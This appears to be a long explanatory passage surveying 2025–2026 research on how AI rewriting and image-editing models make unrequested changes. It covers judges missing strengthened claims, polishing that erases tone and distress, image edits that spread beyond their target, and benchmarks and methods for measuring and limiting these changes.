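| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

No judge approved a bare change but rejected the same change in a rewrite. Even for GLM, the judge with the smallest effect, 17 passages switched from rejection to approval. If rewriting made no difference, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 17 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^17, or about 1 in 65,000.

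Of the 960 planned calls, 36 produced no usable answer, and five of the eight comparisons did not meet the standards for completeness or controls that Kaliutau had set in advance. Every effect would still have the same direction even if all the missing answers had contradicted it.

In one passage, the planted change replaced "often" with "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the bare version because the change altered the claim, but approved the full rewrite, describing the same change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the full rewrite too.

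DeepSeek had detected the change but judged it acceptable. Qwen may often have done the same, since its explanations contained both the old and the new qualifier in 13 of its 27 wrong approvals. Gemma's explanations contained both in none of its 61 wrong approvals, which suggests that it usually missed the change, though counting words is a crude way to tell. A checklist could help with both problems by directing the judge to the qualifiers and defining the standard. Under the shorter instruction, the judge had to decide only whether a passage preserved the source's meaning, with no guidance on whether a stronger adverb counts as a change.

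The checklist result is less certain than the rewriting result. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 seemed to contain another change besides the planted one. This doesn't weaken the rewriting result much, because the judges approved many of those rewrites despite having extra reasons to reject them. But with the checklist, a judge might have rejected a passage because of another change and still missed the planted one. The audit also included no faithful full paraphrases, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have got a perfect score in the checklist condition. The audit therefore doesn't measure how many good rewrites the checklist would block. GLM became slightly stricter even about the heading changes, approving 69 of 77 with the checklist and 74 of 78 without it.

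A single annotator chose the planted changes, and one model, Gemma, wrote all the rewrites and was also one of the four judges. Gemma was the most lenient judge, but it also approved the most bare changes, in passages it had not reworded, so a preference for its own prose can't fully explain its leniency. All four judges were open models, and the passages were chosen to contain clear changes, so the audit doesn't establish how often a production system would approve a changed claim.

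The bare column may have the most useful result for a shop or a hospital: when nothing else in the passage differed, GLM and Qwen together wrongly approved only one change. A program could therefore match each new sentence with its source and have the judge compare one pair at a time, though this gets harder when a rewrite merges or splits sentences. For claims that matter, Kaliutau recommends showing human reviewers the original wording beside the edited sentence.

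### Tone, distress and personal voice

People who ask a model to polish a message rarely think to protect its tone, but readers rely on tone to judge the sender, as when a moderator looks for hostility or a support worker looks for distress. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured how much of this information survives polishing.

The researchers started with messages that people had rated for toxicity, politeness, distress and other qualities. They gave each message to four small open models with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." A separate model, trained on the human ratings, then rated both versions, and the researchers calculated how strongly its ratings correlated with the human ones. Retention is the correlation for the polished messages divided by the correlation for the originals. For toxicity,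 polishing with Llama-3.1-8B reduced the correlation from 0.830 to 0.345, a retention of 42%.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Translation to German and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens changed | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Toxicity retained | 42% | 94% | 92% |
| Politeness retained | 67% | 97% | 89% |
| Distress retained | 86% | 101% | 98% |
| Topic retained | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Back-translation changed twice as many tokens as Qwen3-14B did but kept nearly as much of the toxicity signal, so rewording alone doesn't explain Llama's losses. They seem to come from Llama's tendency to polish text. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and cut repeated punctuation from 84% of those that had it, and readers use both to recognise hostility.

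A reader who knows that people polish their messages can recover only part of the toxicity signal that polishing removes. When Chen and Chen retrained the rating model on polished text, it recovered 39% of the lost signal. The rest was unrecoverable because polishing had made mildly and extremely hostile messages nearly identical. In a simulation where half the senders polished their messages, a ranking by toxicity found 73% of the most hostile tenth who wrote unaided and 6% of those who used Llama.

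Distress changed differently. Llama made messages sound more distressed on average, but it raised distress by 0.61 standard deviations in the calmest fifth of messages and by only 0.27 in the most distressed fifth. A support worker sorting messages by urgency would find the calm and distressed ones closer together. However, the test used no human readers, and Llama-3.1-8B is an old, small model that did much more damage than Qwen3-14B.

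Newer and larger models still alter personal voice. Van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, "I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken", which keeps the meaning but sounds less distressed.

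Some of the changes affect meaning as well as style. The rewrites used fewer words such as "because" and more phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize". If the writer never mentioned gaining any insight, such a phrase adds a claim about the writer's life.

People change less than models do when they revise. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's second draft, and had three models revise the same first drafts. The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56%. The expert's comments may have prompted some larger changes, but emotional language shifted even more when the models revised without the comments.

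Telling a model to preserve voice or tone helps somewhat. In van Nuenen's test, it reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. It worked better at stopping models from adding things, such as emotional words, than at stopping them from removing first-person pronouns. Chen and Chen asked models to keep the writer's exact tone, including any anger or distress. Llama changed as many tokens as before but kept 64% of the toxicity signal instead of 42%. Qwen3-14B kept essentially all of it, but did so by changing only 2% of the tokens, fewer than the 3% it changed when asked to correct grammar. With so little editing, a user who wants better prose in the same tone may not get better prose.

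### Whether users asked for these changes

A reasonable objection is that people who ask for polishing want their text to change. Someone who asks a model to polish an angry message probably wants it to sound less angry, and may not want the recipient to know how angry they were. Chen and Chen accept that polishing can give senders some privacy. Even if the polite wording keeps a moderator from finding hostile senders, it spares the recipients the insults.

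Grawitch makes a similar reply about summaries in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, arguing that whether loosened qualifiers are a serious failure depends on what people think abstracts and summaries are for. A newspaper reader doesn't need every condition that a journal abstract includes.

There is some evidence that users are content. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Compared with people without the model, those who relied on it heavily took a neutral position more often and found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. However, participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the comparison partly reflects what kind of person lets a model write an essay. Satisfaction with an essay written for a study also may not carry over to a letter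 to a friend.

The reply is fairly convincing for tone when the user asks for polish, but much weaker for claims. A doctor who asks for a plainer sentence about a possible pneumonia hasn't asked for the diagnosis to sound more certain, and the patient who reads the sentence hasn't asked for any change. The reply fails when the user has ruled out the change. Students' conclusions changed under grammar-only instructions, and about 40% of Belem and colleagues' rewrites shifted in certainty even when the prompt forbade it. Users also can't meaningfully agree to a change they haven't noticed, and a dropped "perhaps" is easy to miss in a text that otherwise reads better.

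In most cases, the model can tell from the wording of the request what must not change. "Fix the grammar" means changing neither the tone nor the claims, while "Polish this" allows changes to the tone only. A summary may leave claims out, but it shouldn't strengthen the ones it keeps. The model should be more cautious about toning down distress than rudeness, because a calmer message to a doctor or a helpline could delay help. If the polished version sounds less urgent, the model should point this out and offer the original wording.

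## Editing one part of an image and leaving the rest alone

Like models that polish prose, image editors often make changes beyond the one requested. Suppose the owner's photograph shows the bottle between a drinking glass and a printed price card, and the owner asks a model to remove the glass. A good edit removes the glass and its shadow, fills in the table behind them, and leaves the bottle and the card alone. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of unwanted changes by Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editor. It removed an object as asked but also moved an elephant, and it retouched a person's face while adding an object to another picture.

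A program can paste the original pixels back after the edit, but this requires a mask and often leaves a seam. Newer methods intervene while the image is being generated, and most of them identify the region to protect automatically.

### Why the rest of the picture changes

Most editors work on a compressed version of the picture, which *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls a latent code. An encoder makes this code, a denoiser produces a new one, and a decoder turns the new code into pixels. Compression loses fine detail, so a picture that goes straight from the encoder to the decoder comes out slightly different, even without an edit.

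The usual measure of this loss is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For ordinary images, whose brightness levels run from 0 to 255, the formula is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between the two images. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and identical images score infinity. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models*, give 34.33 dB for the encoder and decoder of FLUX.2, a widely used open model. That is a typical error of about 5 levels. Two other designs score 26.85 and 18.82 dB, or errors of about 12 and 29 levels. Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà-VAE*, found values between 28 and 37 dB for the compression in four open models.

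Compression can be lossless. Xu and Zhang's group also store the residual, the difference between the original and the decoder's version, and adding it back restores every pixel. But residuals are hard to generate. The group scored generated pictures by FID, which measures how far they depart statistically from real ones, so lower is better. A generator trained on the ordinary FLUX.2 code scored 10.18, and one that also produced the residual scored 52.31. Shrinking the residual to a hundredth of its size during training brought the score back to 11.66. These tests generated new pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and didn't involve editing. In an edit, a lossless code would preserve the small print on a label only if the denoiser didn't change the print.

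The denoiser often changes parts of a picture that should stay the same. Even after Libman and colleagues modified a decoder so that its pictures encode back to exactly the same code, editors told to keep a picture unchanged still gradually altered it. In Qwen-Image-Edit and similar editors, the network receives the instruction, the original picture and the new picture as one sequence of tokens, in which each image token represents a small patch. Attention lets every token draw on every other, so the words "remove the glass" can affect the patches that show a price card. He and colleagues point out that nothing in this design marks any patches as fixed, so the model has to recreate the card from noise, using the original only as a guide.

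The model follows that guide more closely in some edits than in others. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin, 2026), the later version of *DuET*, measured how much each patch of the new picture attends to the original in FLUX2-Klein 4B. When the model replaced a background, only the foreground that it kept drew heavily on the original. A lighting change drew on the original everywhere, and a make-up edit drew on it only weakly. The model has evidently learned roughly what to copy, but nothing forces it to copy accurately.

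An editing model also has to work out where the edit belongs. *RePlan* (Qu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cluttered desk with an empty red cup and a glass of water, where the instruction is to replace the used cup with a potted plant. A person picks the red cup, but editing models often change similar objects too. Finding the right place is even harder when the edit adds an object, because the original image contains nothing to point to.

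In *PaintBench*, Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured how far edits spread. In June 2026 they tested eleven models on 1,920 generated pictures of geometric shapes, each with an instruction that has exactly one correct result, such as giving a triangle a particular shade of cyan. When the edit should have covered at least 6% of the picture, the models typically changed one to eight times the necessary area. When it should have covered less than 0.1%, they changed about 50 to 1,400 times the necessary area. The researchers counted a pixel as changed only if its colour differed by more than 5 units, on a scale where people can see differences above 2 at a glance, so the figures leave out some noticeable changes.

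PaintBench scores each picture as

score = correctly edited pixels / (pixels that should change + damaged pixels elsewhere)

On PaintBench, returning the image unchanged scores zero. An edit that gets its target exactly right but changes 50 times the necessary area scores 2%, which helps explain the low results. The best model, Nano Banana 2, averaged 17.1%, and GPT-Image-2 averaged 16.3%. Removing a shape was easier, and GPT-Image-2 scored 50.6% on that task. Small errors are harder to see in photographs than in flat shapes, because texture hides them, but a price card is much like a PaintBench picture.

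### What each measure rewards

PSNR can rank a harmless edit below a harmful one. Suppose one edit brightens every pixel of a million-pixel photograph by 5 levels, which few people would notice. The mean squared error is 25, and the PSNR is about 34 dB. A second edit of the same photograph changes a digit on a price card, which makes the price false and puts 200 pixels off by 200 levels each. Its mean squared error is only 200 × 200² / 1,000,000 = 8, so it gets a better PSNR, about 39 dB.

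Measuring a smaller area reverses the ranking. In a rectangle of 4,000 pixels around the price, the wrong digit gives a mean squared error of 2,000 and a PSNR of about 15 dB, while the brightened picture still has a PSNR of 34 dB. An evaluator who knows which elements matter should therefore score each one separately.

Other measures are insensitive to different kinds of change. SSIM, introduced earlier, compares small windows of the two images. A slight, even change in brightness has little effect on it, but it falls sharply if the picture moves by a pixel or two. LPIPS compares the internal responses of a network trained to recognise images, and lower is better. It is closer to human judgement of blur and texture. DINO similarity compares the responses of a network trained on unlabelled images, and is useful for checking whether an object is still recognisably the same. LPIPS and DINO similarity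 both summarise large areas, so one wrong digit is likely to affect them very little.

A judge model can look for unwanted changes, but the result depends on its instructions. *GEditBench v2* (2026) prompts its judge to infer which area the request covers, ignore that area, and decide which of two outputs better preserved everything else. *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, has an over-modification category that covers only the target. In its example, a model removes a cat from a sofa but also deletes a pillow and distorts the sofa, and the judge is told to disregard that damage in this category. A score for unwanted changes can therefore refer to either the target or the rest of the image, depending on the benchmark.

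Pixel measures also depend on which area is compared. Ma, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing*, consider PSNR inadequate for evaluating object removal and replacement, where a successful edit must change the image. Leaving the edited region out of the comparison, as *ComplexBench-Edit* does, avoids this problem if the mask is accurate.

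### Restoring the original during denoising

With a mask, a program can restore the protected area at intermediate steps instead of at the end. The half-finished picture is noisy, so the program first adds the same amount of noise to the original's latent code. In the notation used earlier, where t falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), it calculates

noisy original = (1 − t) × original code + t × starting noise

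blended code = M × edited code + (1 − M) × noisy original

M is the same mask as in the pasting formula. At t = 0.6, the protected area becomes 40% original and 60% noise, which matches the noise level around it. The model then uses the remaining steps to fit the new content to the old.

This protects the area less than pasting finished pixels does, because the denoiser can change it again after the last restoration and the decoder adds its own errors. Restoring the original at more steps preserves it better but leaves less time to blend the join. He and colleagues restore it at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28. Restoring it at step 5 alone produced 71% to 82% of the gain in consistency, depending on the kind of edit. Also restoring it at step 20 slightly lowered naturalness ratings, and they saw artefacts near the edges of objects.

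### Inferring the region from the model's own signals

Few people want to draw a mask, so He and colleagues derive one from signals inside the editor. For "remove the glass", their program measures how strongly each image patch attends to the word "glass", then spreads that signal between patches that attend closely to one another. The patches with the strongest signals form a rough region.

Attention outlines objects poorly, and in one picture it covered only the most conspicuous part of a brick house. The program therefore averages the network's internal features separately inside and outside the rough region that attention marks, then assigns each patch to the average it resembles more. It then keeps the largest connected area, fills any holes and widens the border a little.

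The request determines which image the program searches for the region to edit. To remove a glass, it searches the tokens of the original, where the glass appears. To add an object, it searches the image being generated, because the object appears only there. To replace an object, it searches both and combines the regions. If the program keeps only the largest region, it may leave one object unchanged when the user asks to change two separate ones.

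He et al. tested the method on EdiVal-Bench, which has 572 real photographs. They also tested GRAG, an earlier method that changes how much the editor attends to the instruction and the original image. The consistency score is the average of a pixel comparison and DINO similarity, both measured over the objects and background that should not change. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other two columns, so an editor that returns the image unchanged scores zero.

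| Editor | Requests fulfilled (%) | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step1X-Edit | 59.09 | 94.03 | 74.54 |
| Step1X-Edit with GRAG | 59.62 | 94.60 | 75.10 |
| Step1X-Edit with He and colleagues' method | 60.84 | 94.79 | 75.94 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 70.80 | 90.14 | 79.89 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with GRAG | 67.31 | 93.33 | 79.26 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with He and colleagues' method | 71.15 | 94.37 | 81.94 |

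On Qwen-Image-Edit, the method closed about 43% of the gap between the editor's consistency and a perfect score. It fulfilled about as many requests as the unmodified editor (two more), which suggests that protecting the background did not harm the edits. GRAG also improved consistency but fulfilled 20 fewer requests. Step1X-Edit already preserved more, so it had less room to improve.

Replacement was the only edit type that did worse, with fulfilled requests falling from 87.04% to 85.19%. Those percentages fit a set of 54 requests, which would make the difference a single edit. The method also works poorly when the editor changes the camera angle, because it forces parts of the old layout onto the new view. The result can look like two photographs stitched together.

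### Planning the region with a vision-language model

An editor's internal signals are of little use if the editor has misunderstood which cup the user means. Qu and colleagues' system, RePlan, identifies the right object with a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. The model reasons about the request and then writes a plan. For the desk, the plan has a box around the red cup with a hint to replace it, a box around the water glass with the hint "Keep this glass unchanged", and a general hint to leave everything else alone.

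The editor then carries out the plan in one pass. Of the hints, patches inside a box can attend only to that box's hint and the general one, and background patches can attend only to the general one. The hint about the plant therefore can't directly influence the water glass. All image patches can still attend to one another, which lets a shadow or reflection extend beyond its box.

Qu and colleagues tested RePlan on about 800 requests involving cluttered scenes, posters, charts and tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each result from 1 to 5 for effect (whether the requested change came out right) and for consistency outside the edited region.

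| Editor | Effect, alone | Effect, with RePlan | Consistency, alone | Consistency, with RePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-Kontext-dev | 2.73 | 2.59 | 2.88 | 3.64 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.24 | 3.16 | 1.79 | 3.24 |
| Flux.2-Klein-9B | 3.31 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 3.96 |

Consistency rose a great deal on all three editors, while the effect weakened slightly on two. Twelve experts rated RePlan more favorably than the judge did. They compared 100 pairs of results from Flux.1-Kontext-dev for how well they followed the instruction, and preferred RePlan's version in 35, the plain editor's in 15, and neither in 50.

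Some of the benefit comes from clearer wording. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a direct command without boxes, Flux.1-Kontext-dev scored only 2.61 for consistency. But it beat RePlan, 2.71 to 2.55, on a combined measure that gives little credit for consistency when the edit fails. RePlan scored higher on the plain average of the ratings, 3.46 to 3.23. The ranking therefore depends on how much credit a preserved background gets when the edit is weak.

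RePlan's planner is a small model that Qu and colleagues trained for the task. When they replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, Gemini reasoned well but often drew its boxes in the wrong place. The average rating fell to 2.95, below the 3.22 of the editor alone, so a bad plan can give worse results than no plan. A written plan does let a user see a misplaced box and move it before the editor starts.

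### Refining after a first pass

Another way to find the region is to let the editor make a quick attempt and see what changed. In *SR-Edit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first checked whether the intended changes stand out, using pictures on which people had marked the proper edit region. On average, Qwen-Image-Edit changed pixels 2.3 times as much inside the region as outside it, and 7.7 times as much once the weakest changes were ignored. The changes outside were also scattered, while those inside formed larger areas.

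SR-Edit runs the ordinary edit for the first 30% of its steps, then jumps ahead to a provisional version of the final picture. It compares this picture with the original and chooses the threshold that best separates large differences from small ones. The areas of large difference become the edit region after SR-Edit erases specks, closes small gaps and discards any area under 1,000 pixels.

Over the next few steps, the program compares the model's prediction of the finished picture with the original and corrects everything outside the region back towards the original. The correction grows stronger as the picture becomes clearer. The program then estimates the region again from the improved picture and repeats the correction.

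Because of the 1,000-pixel limit, if the editor accidentally damages a 200-pixel digit away from the main edit, SR-Edit should treat the damage as noise and restore the original digit. But if the owner has asked for a new digit on the price card, SR-Edit could treat that as noise too and restore the old price.

The main comparison covers 497 requests from ImgEdit-Bench. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare the output with the original. CLIP measures how well the output matches the instruction, and the last column is a judge model's overall rating. Follow-Your-Shape and SpotEdit are other methods that infer the region automatically.

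| Editor and method | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | CLIP ↑ | Judge ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 16.58 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 26.68 | 2.69 |
| with SR-Edit | 16.94 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 25.07 | 2.75 |
| AnyEdit | 18.95 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 25.15 | 2.82 |
| with SR-Edit | 19.19 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 25.21 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit 2511 | 14.92 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 26.16 | 3.84 |
| with Follow-Your-Shape | 14.96 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 26.03 | 3.59 |
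| with SpotEdit | 16.55 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 26.11 | 3.91 |
| with SR-Edit | 17.40 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 26.80 | 3.94 |
| Step1X-Edit v1p2 | 15.96 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 25.89 | 4.00 |
| with Follow-Your-Shape | 15.93 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 25.84 | 4.03 |
| with SpotEdit | 16.77 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 25.91 | 4.08 |
| with SR-Edit | 16.48 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 26.09 | 4.01 |

SR-Edit improved all three measures of similarity to the original image on every editor, but SpotEdit had a higher SSIM on Qwen-Image-Edit and a higher PSNR and judge's rating on Step1X-Edit. The similarity measures cover the whole image, including the part that was supposed to change, so an edit that changes too little would also improve them. The CLIP scores and judge's ratings mostly held steady or rose, which is some evidence that this didn't happen. The exception is InstructPix2Pix, whose CLIP score fell from 26.68 to 25.07.

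A second benchmark, PIE-Bench, gives cleaner evidence because people marked the regions that should not change. In those regions, SR-Edit raised Qwen-Image-Edit's SSIM from 0.87 to 0.94 and cut its LPIPS from 0.082 to 0.047. The match between the edited region and its description fell only slightly, from 26.99 to 26.90, so most of the improvement came from preserving the right areas rather than from making weaker edits.

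The second estimate of the region is essential. With only the first, the judge's rating on Qwen-Image-Edit was 3.60, lower than the unmodified editor's 3.84, because the early region was inaccurate and the program then enforced it. The full method takes about 40% longer than an ordinary edit.

### When preservation weakens the edit

Any method that keeps an edited image close to the original can also interfere with the change the user wants. In one failure, SR-Edit was asked to replace a wooden cabin with a tent and produced a hybrid of the two because it had protected part of the cabin.

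Libman and colleagues limit edits without using a mask or any other marked region. They assume that wanted changes are strong and local, while unwanted ones are weak and widespread. After an edit, their program separates the difference between the old and new latent codes into coarse and fine detail, undoes every change below a threshold, and keeps the rest. This adds almost no time.

But a change of style or lighting is also widespread and often weak. It raises the program's estimate of how much the editor is drifting, which raises the threshold and removes more of the edit. In a test of six such edits, the correction weakened all six and almost completely reversed the change of style. An owner who wants the whole photograph to look like late afternoon is better off without the correction. The opposite error is also possible, because a wrong digit on the price card is a strong, local change,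 and the program could easily treat it as intended.

Troeshestova and colleagues studied the same trade-off but asked whether editors follow the original too closely. For six of the 50 denoising steps, they removed the original picture from the model's input and replaced the instruction with a description of the desired result. They then returned to ordinary editing. The table shows results on GIE-Bench, where SSIM is measured outside the edit mask and GPT-4.1 rates preservation from 0 to 10.

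| Editor | Correct edits (%) | SSIM | Judged preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX2-Klein 4B | 73.40 → 76.46 | 0.805 → 0.781 | 7.65 → 7.57 |
| FLUX2-Klein 9B | 77.94 → 81.28 | 0.939 → 0.899 | 8.70 → 8.54 |
| BAGEL | 67.16 → 72.38 | 0.960 → 0.952 | 7.90 → 7.86 |

Edits improved on all three models. As in the *DuET* results, SSIM fell significantly but the judge's ratings did not. Troeshestova and colleagues think SSIM fell mostly because of small shifts that viewers wouldn't notice. That is plausible, but the pattern would be the same if the judge missed small damage, and they did not compare either measure with human opinion.

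The model can work without the original image for only so long. When the original was removed at step 5 and never brought back, FLUX2-Klein 4B made 81.84% of the edits correctly, but SSIM dropped to 0.54. That might be acceptable for a mood picture, but if a product photograph includes a price, even the smaller loss of SSIM is reason enough to zoom in and check that the price hasn't changed.

### Shadows, reflections and other dependent changes

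The glass's shadow, which usually lies outside the mask, can also distort the scores. If the shadow covers 2% of the unmasked area and makes the table there 60 levels darker, an editor that correctly removes it has a mean squared error of 0.02 × 60² = 72 outside the mask. That is a PSNR of about 30 dB, worse than the score of the picture that was 5 levels too bright. An editor that removes the glass but leaves its shadow gets a perfect score.

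Inferred regions can also leave out things that should change. A region built from patches that resemble the glass may well omit its shadow, and restoration then keeps the shadow in the image, just as pasting does. SR-Edit has an advantage because it bases the region on what the editor changed. If the first attempt removes a dark shadow, the edit region should include it, but a faint shadow could still fall below the threshold.

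Benchmarks have only recently begun to test whether an edit's physical effects are realistic. *PICABench* (2025) found that existing benchmarks focused on whether the editor completed the instruction and overlooked the edit's physical effects. It scores eight aspects of physical realism, covering optics, mechanics and changes of state, and found that most mainstream editors fell well short. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) asks a judge a separate question about physical consistency, including the direction and strength of shadows and the behaviour of reflections. The judge must answer no whenever it is unsure, which reduces the number of bad edits that pass but also fails some good ones.

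Judges can unfairly penalise changes that follow from the requested edit, such as removing an object's shadow along with the object. In *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing* (2026), a judge receives the original, the output and a copy of the original with the intended region painted over. It scores "leakage", meaning edits outside the painted area. A judge that follows this rubric closely will penalise the shadow's removal unless the shadow is painted over too. The *GEditBench v2* prompt covers unintended changes outside the target, so the judge has to decide whether a missing shadow was intended.

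In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checks each edit against a list drawn up from the instruction and the original pictures. It judges preservation relative to the instruction, so a requested change is not an error. A checklist could include "the glass's shadow is gone" as a goal and "the price is still £24.00" as something to preserve. Using the same list for every editor makes the comparison fairer, but Gemini may not examine effects missing from the list.

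A pixel measure can handle shadows if there is a picture of the correct result. PaintBench has one for every request, but its flat shapes cast no shadows. *PhyEditBench* (2026) takes 238 cases from real videos, whose later frames show what happened to the scene. A real frame shows one way a physical process can look, so a strict pixel comparison would give a lower score to a different but equally plausible edit.

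For most photographs no such picture exists, so judges are better for shadows and reflections, and pixel measures are better for elements the edit can't affect. An evaluator can combine them by dividing the picture into three zones: the glass, which must change; the price card, which must not; and the table around the glass, which may change if the light requires it. A program can compare the card with the original pixel by pixel, while a judge decides whether the table looks right. The bottle is harder to assign to one zone, because its steel may have reflected the glass while its label should look the same as before.

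## Keeping a product the same in a new scene

To show the bottle on a mountain path, a model has to redraw it, because its lighting, size and angle may all change. The bottle's shape, true colour, logo, label text and any pattern must stay the same.

Pasting the original image of a product into a new scene keeps its details but rarely looks right. In *Preserving Product Fidelity in Large Scale Image Recontextualization with Diffusion Models*, Malhi, Dutta and colleagues (2025) call this method, background swapping, the most common one that preserves product details. It can't relight the product realistically, show it from a new angle or put another object partly in front of it. A model that redraws the product can do all of these things, but it may also change the product. In *DiTailed*, a study from Amazon, Taioli, Coelho and colleagues asked image-editing models to take one object from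 a photograph and show it on a white background, turned to the left. The results included a pillow with a new pattern, a seat without its cup holder and a sofa with a different shape.

Turning the bottle also reveals parts that the photograph doesn't show, so the model has to invent them. That may be harmless for a patch of plain steel but not for a safety warning, for which the owner would need to supply a second photograph.

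Many systems also discard detail before they generate an image. Sung, Kye and colleagues (2026) report in *RefGC-SR²* that these systems commonly shrink the user's photograph to a fixed size, such as 512 by 512 pixels or even 224 by 224. Print that is 16 pixels high in a 2,048-pixel photograph is 4 pixels high at 512, which is too small to tell many letters apart.

### Checking the product and its label

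Segmented similarity compares only the product, because the background is meant to change. One program cuts the product out of both pictures, and another turns each cut-out into a vector and calculates the cosine between the two vectors. The vectors usually come from the CLIP or DINO networks mentioned earlier, so the score stays high when the lighting changes, but also when a letter on the product is wrong.

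For lettering, a text-recognition program reads the label and an evaluator calculates the character error rate (CER):

CER = edit distance in characters / number of characters in the correct text

Suppose the bottle's label reads "FELL 750 ML", which is 11 characters with spaces, and the new picture has "FEEL 750 M". One letter is wrong and one is missing, so the CER is 2/11, or about 18%. If the new picture had "FELL 150 ML", the CER would be only 1/11, or about 9%, even though the volume would be wrong. The share of outputs with no errors is often more useful than the average CER for labels, as it is for prices.

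The recognition program can also make mistakes. Curved and decorative lettering is hard to read, and a vision-language model may correct a misspelling as it transcribes, as the small Qwen models did with damaged page images. A misspelt label could then pass as correct.

People check for everything else, such as a missing rivet or a logo with the wrong proportions. Malhi and colleagues asked people eight questions about each picture, including whether the product and its logo were reproduced faithfully and whether a business owner would use it. A picture passed only if at least two of three raters answered yes to every question. The correlation between automatic similarity scores and human ratings was only 0.4, so the scores accounted for about 16% of the variation in the ratings.

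### How ProductConsistency makes its training data

Training an editor on labels requires thousands of products whose exact wording is known, but photographs in existing collections often show text that is partly hidden or too small to read. Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) therefore invented the products used in *ProductConsistency*.

Khanna and colleagues listed 131 kinds of item in eight categories, from snacks to electronics. A language model made up a brand for each product, with a name, colours and a typeface, and wrote a description that included 5 to 12 words to print on the packaging. GPT-Image-1 drew several pictures from each of about 3,000 descriptions. A text-recognition program then read every picture, and they kept only those where the text matched the description exactly. That left 2,002 products.

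They next had an editor put every product on a supermarket shelf five times, with different random starting noise. Products whose five results varied a lot in quality went into the set for reinforcement learning (RL). RL strengthens good outputs, so the model has to produce some to begin with. The other 1,133 products went into the set for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

For SFT, they paired each product with 100 requests, such as placing it on a café table in soft daylight. A fast editor, Qwen-Image-Lightning, produced several candidate pictures for each product and request, and the text-recognition program again discarded any with incorrect text. The final SFT set has 87,242 pairs of an original and an edited picture. The RL set has 869 products with 10 requests each.

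The filter checks only text. If the editor bent a bottle's neck but spelled its label correctly, the picture could become a training target, and the model would learn to bend bottle necks.

In the RL stage, the model produced 16 pictures for each request, and two rewards with equal weight scored them. One reward used the CER. For the other, which Khanna and colleagues call Cyclic Consistency, a vision-language model wrote a caption of the product in the edited picture. A program then compared this caption with the description from which GPT-Image-1 had drawn the product:

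reward = cosine(vector of the original description, vector of the new caption)

So the reward never looks at the original picture.

### Results by training stage

The benchmark has 174 further products made in the same way, and people checked their text. Each product has five requests written for it, 870 in all. The table shows both models that Khanna and colleagues trained. GPT-5.1 gave the last four scores, from 0 to 10. The last of these, the overall score, is the average of the other three.

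| Model and stage | Text error ↓ | Segmented CLIP ↑ | Segmented DINO ↑ | Product ↑ | Text ↑ | Appearance ↑ | Overall ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 1.068 | 0.873 | 0.708 | 8.46 | 7.60 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
| after SFT | 0.780 | 0.879 | 0.695 | 8.28 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.01 |
| after SFT and RL | 0.208 | 0.925 | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |
| Flux.1-Kontext-dev | 0.149 | 0.921 | 0.811 | 8.71 | 8.91 | 7.95 | 8.52 |
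| after SFT | 0.129 | 0.922 | 0.799 | 8.73 | 8.98 | 7.95 | 8.55 |
| after SFT and RL | 0.120 | 0.922 | 0.812 | 8.80 | 9.07 | 7.99 | 8.62 |

Khanna and colleagues calculate the text error by matching each word on the new label to a word on the old one and adding up the CERs of the pairs, so the total is not a percentage. "FEEL 750 M" would score 1/4 for the first word, 0 for the second and 1/2 for the third, or 0.75 in total. On a label of eight or nine words, Qwen's original score of 1.068 is an average error of about 12% per word, and its final score of 0.208 is about 2%.

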